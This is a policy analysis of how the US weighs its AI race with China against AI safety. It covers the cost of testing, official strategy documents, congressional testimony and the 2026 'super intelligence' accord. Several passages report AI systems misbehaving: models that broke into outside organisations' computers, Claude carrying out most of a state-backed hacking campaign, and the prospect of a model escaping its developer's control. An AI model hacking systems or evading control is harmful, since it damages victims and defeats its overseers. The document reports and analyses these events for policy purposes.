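Alexander estimates the cost of testing from the budgets of two nonprofits that do similar work, METR and Apollo Research. He puts their yearly budgets at $5 million and $15 million, and allows $25 million for a large company that pays higher salaries. He expects training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would matter more than the tests themselves, and suggested about 1% in all. He adds another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which safety advocates seemed likely to want next.

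He puts the American advantage in computing power at tenfold. If costs rose by 2%, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large. At 3.25 months per doubling, that difference shortens the lead by about three days. The loss would be up to six days on Alexander's own view that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years.

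Losing three days does a little harm, so the rules would have to reduce the risk from American systems slightly to be worthwhile. With a sharp finish line and a d of 0.3, they would have to lower it by about 0.13 percentage points, from 10% to 9.87%. In a gradual contest, the required reduction is 0.03 points. Even with a sharp finish line and a d of 1, it is only about 0.4 points.

Alexander contrasts this with selling advanced chips to China, which by Institute for Progress estimates could shrink a 30-fold American advantage to 1.7-fold, a loss of more than 13 months of lead by the same conversion. He finds it odd that David Sacks and others oppose safety rules because of China while supporting chip sales. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026.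 None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments to China of the H200, the chip the administration had agreed to let it sell there.

A rule can set the US back further against China if it affects people who use AI as well as the companies that build it. Alexander's example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which would make schools, hospitals and businesses check every year whether their AI systems discriminate. Small organisations might give up on AI altogether. He thinks China accepts that its models lag and hopes to win by using AI more widely, in factories, robots and drones. If he is right, a law that slows adoption helps China more than one that makes OpenAI run more tests.

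He also argues that safety rules might help the United States. Visible American caution could strengthen Chinese officials who want caution too. Light rules that prevent an early disaster could also spare the industry a panicked reaction like the one aviation faced after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both effects are plausible, but he does not estimate their size.

### Friction, growing rules and real slowdowns

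Strange Loop Canon accepts most of Alexander's points but rejects his conclusion. Its main objection is that a company can't keep safety work separate from everything else. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, but in the blog's view they slow the business by far more than 2.5%. Rules might also deter the young researchers AI companies most want to hire.

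Alexander's 1% allows for some of this, since it is ten times his estimate for the tests alone. If friction made the rules cost ten times more again, or 20% of training costs, the United States would lose nearly four weeks of lead. If there is also a sharp finish line and d is 0.3, the rules would have to lower American risk by a little over one percentage point to justify that loss. The Facebook example does not show that friction is that large, and the blog concedes that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to be worth the delay. Companies' actual spending on complying with SB 53 or the European Union's AI Act would be better evidence than an outsider's estimate or an analogy with lawyers.

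Rules also tend to accumulate. Strange Loop Canon cites banking after 2008 and aviation after 2001, where sensible first steps led to a growing regulatory apparatus. Alexander accepts that ten measures, each adding 10% to the cost of training, could change the outcome of a close race. Together they would double that cost, using up about 3.25 months, or nearly half, of the present lead.

American AI policy has moved in that direction since Alexander wrote his essay, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) released as audio in December 2025. A year later, leading American developers had promised the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a report that the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require audits and disclosure when AI systems help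 build their successors. Alexander expected demands for audits, but his 2% does not include a mandatory government review of 30 to 60 days.

It is hard to tell how much of this is a ratchet, because governments ought to respond to new dangers, such as the AI agents that broke into outside organisations' computers in 2026. Someone worried about rules accumulating could ask for each one to expire after a few years unless Congress renews it, which would make it easier to drop those that achieve little.

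The weakest part of Alexander's argument, when applied to current proposals, is that it estimates the lead lost to testing and disclosure but not to a slowdown. He notes that most people who want a pause want a mutual one, with China bound by treaty. But the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei has suggested is far longer than three days. If such a wait shortened the lead by three months, then to be worthwhile it would have to remove about 4.5 of the 10 percentage points of American risk at a d of 0.3 with a sharp finish line, or about 1.2 points in a gradual contest.

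Amodei could reasonably claim that extra time at the right moment would cut the risk by that much, and the loss would halve if China slowed by half as much as the United States. But he needs that argument to defend a slowdown, because the fact that safety rules add only 1 or 2% to training costs doesn't justify one. Likewise, the danger of a slowdown is no reason to reject SB 53.

### What governments spend now

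Congress gave CAISI, the American testing centre, $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, out of $55 million for AI work at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). CAISI's $10 million equals the value of one statistical life, so it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 340 million. No plausible estimate of China's chances of AI dominance would reverse that result.

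Alexander points out that American AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Every $100 billion is 10,000 times CAISI's budget.

The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding to $28 million for 2027. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, say that part of the purpose is America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The money would also fund tests related to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological threats, and studies of advanced Chinese models. Members of Congress who want full funding for NIST also appeal to keeping the country's edge. Fear of a rival can thus raise spending on safety tests, as we would expect for a measure that requires money but no time.

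That justification could still distort what CAISI does. In the running example, American systems account for 73% of the risk to Americans, so an evaluator that concentrated on Chinese models would neglect most of the danger. Studying Chinese models does help officials estimate the lead more accurately.

CAISI may not get the increase. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter on congressional spending, described the budget negotiations as deadlocked three weeks before the 11 December deadline. The budget request containing that increase would also cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million.

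CAISI has problems besides money. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the centre, whose name now includes "Super Intelligence", had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money. If an evaluator can't disclose the dangers it finds, it does little to lower r_o, whatever its budget.

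Britain spends about eight times as much on its institute, although its AI industry is much smaller. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) planned to give UK AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). UK AISI also runs the Alignment Project, an international research fund of over £27 million. OpenAI and Microsoft have pledged money to the fund, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Because UK AISI tests American models, Americans benefit from this work without paying for most of it.

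The United States spends considerably more on protecting its lead. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, received $235 million for 2026, up 25%, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Alexander reported that about $50 million a year went to chip controls before the increase, and that experts considered this too little to stop smuggling. Someone with a high d and someone who wants more time for safety work should both want spending on chip controls to grow.

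### Fear of China as a reason to build faster

Many people draw the opposite lesson from the rivalry, that the government should help American companies build more powerful AI sooner, with subsidies, cheap electricity or fewer rules. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants the United States to win so that "our way of life is not displaced by the much darker Chinese vision". Panickssery replies that China is not going to invade and topple the United States, which is to claim that d is low.

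The pass test works for faster building too. Suppose a subsidy lowers China's chance of being first by three percentage points, but the haste makes American systems more dangerous. The most that it can add to the American risk and still be worthwhile depends on d:

| Loss ratio (d) | Largest acceptable rise in r_o |
|---|---|
| 0.06 (the sceptic) | 0.4 points |
| 0.3 | 1.1 points |
| 1 | 3.3 points |

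A high d therefore supports building faster, as long as the added danger stays within these limits. But better security that lowered China's chance by the same three points would add no danger. An official who fears China should fund security and export enforcement first, and consider building faster only when those options run out. Faster American building may also provoke faster Chinese building, which would cancel some of the gain in q without reducing the added danger.

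Public money would not speed up AI development much in any case. At 3.25 months per doubling, a 1% subsidy for training costs is worth less than a day and a half of lead, so if a 1% rise in those costs wouldn't decide the race, the subsidy wouldn't either. Cheaper power or faster permits for data centres might achieve more, because they remove delays that companies can't pay to avoid.

A government can fund both AI security and domestic AI companies. Britain's autumn 2026 Budget included at least £415 million for the first and £140 million for the second, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). Much of the security money is for biological and cyber defences, but the £120 million for UK AISI alone is twice the £60 million the government added to its fund for investing in British AI companies.

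Cutting safety spending in the United States would free almost no money for the AI race. If American companies spend $100 billion on computing power and the government adds all $10 million of CAISI's funding, the country gains about 20 minutes of lead.

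## How official US strategy documents weigh competition with China against AI safety

No US president or agency has published a calculation comparing Chinese dominance with an AI catastrophe, but presidents and agencies have written a good deal about both dangers. Eight documents contain most of the official position.

The National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress in 2018 and chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, published its final report in March 2021. President Biden signed an executive order on safe AI in October 2023 and a National Security Memorandum on AI a year later. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. President Trump signed an AI order in January 2025, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025)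 in July. His National Security Strategy came out in late 2025 and the National Defense Strategy in January 2026.

| Document | Feared loss to a rival | Risks from AI itself | Steps for the race | Steps for safety | Which prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI commission, 2021 | China overtakes the US in AI within a decade | Unreliable weapons, accidental escalation, engineered diseases | $32 billion a year for civilian AI research by 2026; a two-generation lead in chips | Testing; human control of nuclear weapons; talks with China and Russia | The race |
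| Biden's order, 2023 | Misuse by foreign hackers | Help with weapons and cyberattacks; AI that evades human control | Easier visas for AI experts | Compulsory reports on large training runs and safety tests | Safety, but with no delay |
| Biden's memorandum, 2024 | Ground lost to strategic competitors | The same, and AI that builds other dangerous AI | Faster military adoption; protection from spies | Voluntary tests before release; limits on military uses | Agencies have to balance them |
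| US-China commission, 2024 | China reaches AGI first | None in its main recommendation | A Manhattan Project-style programme | None in its main recommendation | The race |
| Trump's order, 2025 | Loss of American dominance | Ideological bias | Repeal of Biden's AI policies | None | The race |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Others set the standards and take the economic and military benefits | Help with weapons and cyberattacks; models nobody fully understands | Fewer rules, faster building permits, chip controls | Research on control; testing; biosecurity | The race |
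| National Security Strategy, 2025 | Loss of technological and military advantage | None | American technology and standards worldwide | None | No conflict discussed |
| National Defense Strategy, 2026 | Chinese domination of the Indo-Pacific | None | AI in arms production | None | No conflict discussed |

None of these documents contains a rule for choosing between competition with China and AI safety, so the judgements about which prevails are rough. The 2021 commission came closest to facing a direct conflict between the two. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it doubted that China and Russia would comply.

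### What changed and what stayed the same

Biden's 2023 order was the only one of the eight documents to put a legal duty on AI companies for the sake of safety. It required any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, more computing than anyone had used at the time, to report the training run and its safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Three days later he made American AI dominance official policy and gave his staff 180 days to write an action plan, according to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*.

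The resulting plan has 90 policy actions and puts speed first. *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*, a law firm's summary, describes the plan's goals as nonbinding and notes that agencies have to remove regulations that might slow AI development. But the plan also includes research into how models work and how to control them, tests for dangerous capabilities, and defences against engineered diseases. These measures cost money but cause little or no delay, so even an official who dreads Chinese dominance should support them.

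The two presidents differ less in this respect than their language implies. None of the eight documents would require a company to stop training a model or delay releasing one. Biden's order let companies keep working while they filed their reports. This suggests that the government had not accepted the case for deliberately slowing AI development in either 2023 or 2025.

In June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's national security memorandum too, with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. That fairly describes the emphasis, but Trump also told agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable and controllable, and gave security officials 120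 days to submit standard methods for testing it. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, which is close to what many safety researchers want.

The tests in NSPM-11 apply to AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use. Biden's memorandum had also asked the government's AI testing institute to arrange voluntary tests of at least two frontier AI models before their public release. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 now covers reviews of new commercial models. The order makes it policy to harden American computer systems against external threats and protect American technology from theft (Federal Register, 2026). Its measures include a classified set of benchmarks for AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*.

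The framework for these reviews is voluntary and confidential. In September 2026 a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Officials have good reasons to keep some tests secret, since a published test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could be useful to a terrorist. But if the procedure is secret too, outsiders can't tell whether a review could ever delay a dangerous model. Chinese officials can't tell either, so the reviews do little to persuade them that American developers are being careful.

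### The losses behind the word dominance

The eight documents describe fairly mild losses compared with their language about winning. Other countries might set technical standards, take more of the economic gains, or obtain better weapons. None of the documents explains how China could rule Americans or give them orders indefinitely. By the earlier estimates, a smaller US market share and a temporary Chinese military edge give a loss ratio (d) of at most about 0.05, where 1 would mean Chinese dominance is as bad as an AI catastrophe.

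At that value, the safety measure in the running example passes the cost-benefit test unless it raises China's chance of being first by more than 14 percentage points. If the race has a sharp finish line and the United States leads by seven months, it could give up about three and a half months of that lead to cut the risk from American systems by two percentage points. The losses officials have described would therefore justify much more delay than any of them has proposed. Officials may also fear something worse, such as lasting coercion, but if so, they should say that and explain how it would happen.

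Trump's strategy documents set two different goals. The AI Action Plan calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The National Defense Strategy says the goal is not to dominate China but to stop China from dominating the United States and its allies.

These goals can lead to opposite decisions. On the earlier figures for a gradual contest, giving up a month of the American lead lowers the chance of American dominance about nine times as much as it raises the chance of Chinese dominance. An official who follows the National Defense Strategy would count only the rise in the chance of Chinese dominance and could accept the delay for a modest gain in safety. An official who follows the AI Action Plan would count the larger fall in the chance of American dominance and could reject the same delay.

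### An explicit choice of speed

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, has made the most explicit choice between the two dangers. In a memo dated 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification policies among the possible "blockers" to rapid use of AI and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He also wants the armed forces to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

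Hegseth does not define alignment, so he may partly have meant agreement between offices. If he meant AI that does what its developers intend, his sentence is a cost-benefit test without numbers. On the earlier figures, a safety measure that uses up one month of a seven-month lead and cuts the risk from American systems by two percentage points fails this test only if d is above about 0.45. Someone who expects a Chinese victory to lead to a temporary military disadvantage should not agree with Hegseth about that measure, though someone who expects conquest might.

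His sentence is also about using AI rather than building it. If the Pentagon spent an extra month testing a finished model, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep developing the next one, and the American lead in models would stay the same. The harm would be slower military adoption, which matters most if a war is close. But a faulty system could do a lot of damage in a war, so a general might want the extra month for purely military reasons.

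NSPM-11 contains a less obvious conflict between speed and safety. Trump ordered agencies to make sure that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier that withdraws its product in the middle of an operation. But withdrawing a closed model is also one way a developer can respond if it discovers the model is dangerous. The government would have to approve the withdrawal first, and the memorandum sets no deadline for that decision.

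The US-China commission went further than Hegseth. In 2024 it recommended a publicly funded race to AGI, which it defined as AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Critics objected that the commission offered little evidence that Beijing had a similar programme. Katzke and Futerman raise a more basic objection, that such a project would itself increase the risk of war, loss of control and dictatorship. The commission's recommendation does not answer this objection. Congress has not created the recommended programme, which might add little speed anyway because private companies are spending so much on AI.

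### How witnesses put the argument to Congress

Members of Congress mostly hear about the trade-off from people who want the United States to stay ahead. For example, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security and a former coordinator of technology policy on Biden's National Security Council, testified before a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) describes the two countries as competing to build the best models, spread their AI around the world, and use it in their economies and armed forces.

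According to Chhabra, China added more than 400 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and can build more than 200 times as many ships. But he said the best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and probably about a hundred times as many American-designed chips were being made. He concluded that access to chips and the machines that make them was the most important factor Washington could control. Three of his four recommendations were about restricting Chinese access to chips, chipmaking equipment, computing power and American models.

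His remaining recommendation was a set of voluntary standards for trustworthy AI, developed with allies. As a first step, companies might test their models before release and publish the results. He presented these standards mainly as protection against Chinese models and as a way to make foreign buyers prefer American ones. This argument may persuade senators who worry about China to support safety tests, but it gives them little idea that most of the catastrophe risk to Americans may come from American systems.

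Chhabra's main example of the Chinese threat illustrates the problem. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers who had attacked about 30 organisations and who, in its assessment, worked for the Chinese state. They used Anthropic's own model, Claude, which carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. The attack is evidence of hostile Chinese intentions, but it is also a reason to improve the safeguards on American models. Better safeguards would have protected the victims without any change in China.

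Chhabra ended by calling the stakes for America's security, economy and values "incalculable". Taken literally, that would rule out comparing them with the risk of catastrophe. A senator could still have asked him how much of the US lead he would give up for a given improvement in safety.

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. Two years later, at a Senate hearing on winning the AI race, he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. Chinese models had improved in the meantime, among other changes, but the risks he had warned about in 2023 remained.

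In June 2025 Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, told a House committee that there were two races with China. He thought the United States should win the commercial and military one, but that a race to uncontrolled superintelligence would be dangerous for both countries. This distinction is useful in cost-benefit analysis because a lead in drones or ordinary software may reduce the danger from China without adding much to the risk of AI catastrophe.

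### What Trump has said and done since September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has ordered the government to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI". According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, he said on the day of the signing that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place.

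The companies promised four layers of protection:

- controls on what their models can do, including controls to stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the process.

Unlike most of the Trump administration's documents, the accord directly addresses a danger from American systems. It came after several American models had broken into other organisations' computers. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable, and that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting without signing.

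The auditors will report to a committee of each company's own board. If they find something alarming, the government and the company's competitors may not hear about it. In race models, a company that can't see whether its rivals are keeping their promises may cut its own precautions for fear that they have already cut theirs.

The companies have since accepted deadlines. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in early December they agreed to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team and announce a process for controlling their models by 31 December 2026. They also committed to setting minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. These dates make it possible to check whether the companies are acting, but they don't determine what should happen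 to a model that fails an audit.

Trump also created the "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's response. Jay Clayton will lead it, and it will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, public interest groups and religious organisations (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It began work with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

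In November the Justice Department added its own task force. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its job as protecting American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. The task force could reduce theft and misuse, but it would do little about a model that escapes its developer's control on its own.

The administration has also been talking to China. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that Trump and President Xi Jinping ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement. Their governments did agree to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology super intelligence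 and the Chinese State Council calls it AI.

According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said in November that the channel would let either country promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That exchange could make Chinese systems less dangerous, but an official who believed that coming second to China in AI was as bad as extinction would see much less reason to help.

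Later that month Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement contains this agreement. In November 2024 Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The new understanding covers far more decisions but gives officers less guidance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that nobody has worked out enough concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or worsen a war. Without such scenarios, it is hard to know which decisions a human has to make.

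At a summit in Shenzhen the same month, Trump opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI. He called it "almost completely good" but said it has some bad elements that need watching. He can reject a slowdown and still support audits, incident reports and a hotline, because these need not slow American companies down. Nothing he signed between September and early December requires a company to give up any of its lead.

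Congress may take a different view. Democrats won majorities in the November elections, according to Engadget, and at least one, Representative Yassamin Ansari, wants much more than audits. She called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027. Most Democrats have not gone that far, and Trump could veto such a bill.

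### The numbers that are missing

None of the eight documents or the later orders and agreements publicly estimates how much Americans would lose from Chinese dominance or from an AI catastrophe, or states how much risk from American AI would be tolerable. Only the 2021 commission gave a figure for the lead the United States should keep over China. It wanted a lead of at least two generations in advanced chips, or roughly four to six years.

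In September 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, rejected the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead. He said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Chhabra, who had worked for Sullivan, used the same words about AI in his Senate testimony three years later, and Amodei wants much the same thing. Under that goal, officials have no way to tell when the lead is large enough to give up some of it for safety.

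Many supporters of the AI Action Plan do not see this as a fault. In *Winning the AI Race*, Bajraktari, who heads the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that grew out of the 2021 commission, called the plan the Trump administration's most consequential AI policy so far. Supporters can reasonably argue that strategy papers set direction and that agencies work out the costs later, when they write budgets and regulations. They can also argue that a president who published exactly how much danger he would accept might encourage rivals to test it. Federal rules on cost-benefit analysis also largely exempt military and foreign policy.

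The government may have made estimates that it hasn't published, since NSPM-11 calls for a classified annex and Hegseth's memo already has one. But regulators and AI companies make many of the decisions about speed and safety, and most of them will never read those annexes.

Other American policies have included such numbers. In the 1960s Defense Secretary Robert McNamara decided that the US had enough nuclear weapons if those that survived a Soviet first strike could kill about a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. The standard was partly arbitrary, but it helped him refuse requests for more missiles. The Federal Aviation Administration limits the expected number of public casualties from a commercial rocket launch to 1 in 10,000.

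AI risk is much harder to estimate than the risk from a falling rocket, so a precise limit could give false confidence. A strategy could still include a rougher rule. For example, the president could tell agencies to accept a month's delay for testing whenever the measured US lead is above six months, and to review the rule if the lead shrinks. Officials would then debate the six-month threshold, which would be more useful than debating whether the United States should win.

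### China's plan has the same gaps

China's State Council published its main long-term strategy, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, in July 2017. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition. Its goals for 2030 were to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation and to build a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion. The plan also called for safe, reliable and controllable AI, with systems for monitoring and assessing the risks. The State Council did not estimate what Chinese citizens would lose if the United States stayed ahead, or how much growth they should give up for safety.

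American witnesses tend to quote what Chinese leaders say about competition and leave out what they say about risk. Chhabra told senators that in April 2025 Xi urged the Communist Party's leaders to "face up to the gap" in AI technology, which Chhabra took as evidence that China is determined to overtake the United States. According to Chinese state media, Xi also told the same meeting that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for early warnings and emergency plans. Quoting Trump's remarks about winning without mentioning the accord he signed that day would give an equally incomplete picture of American policy.
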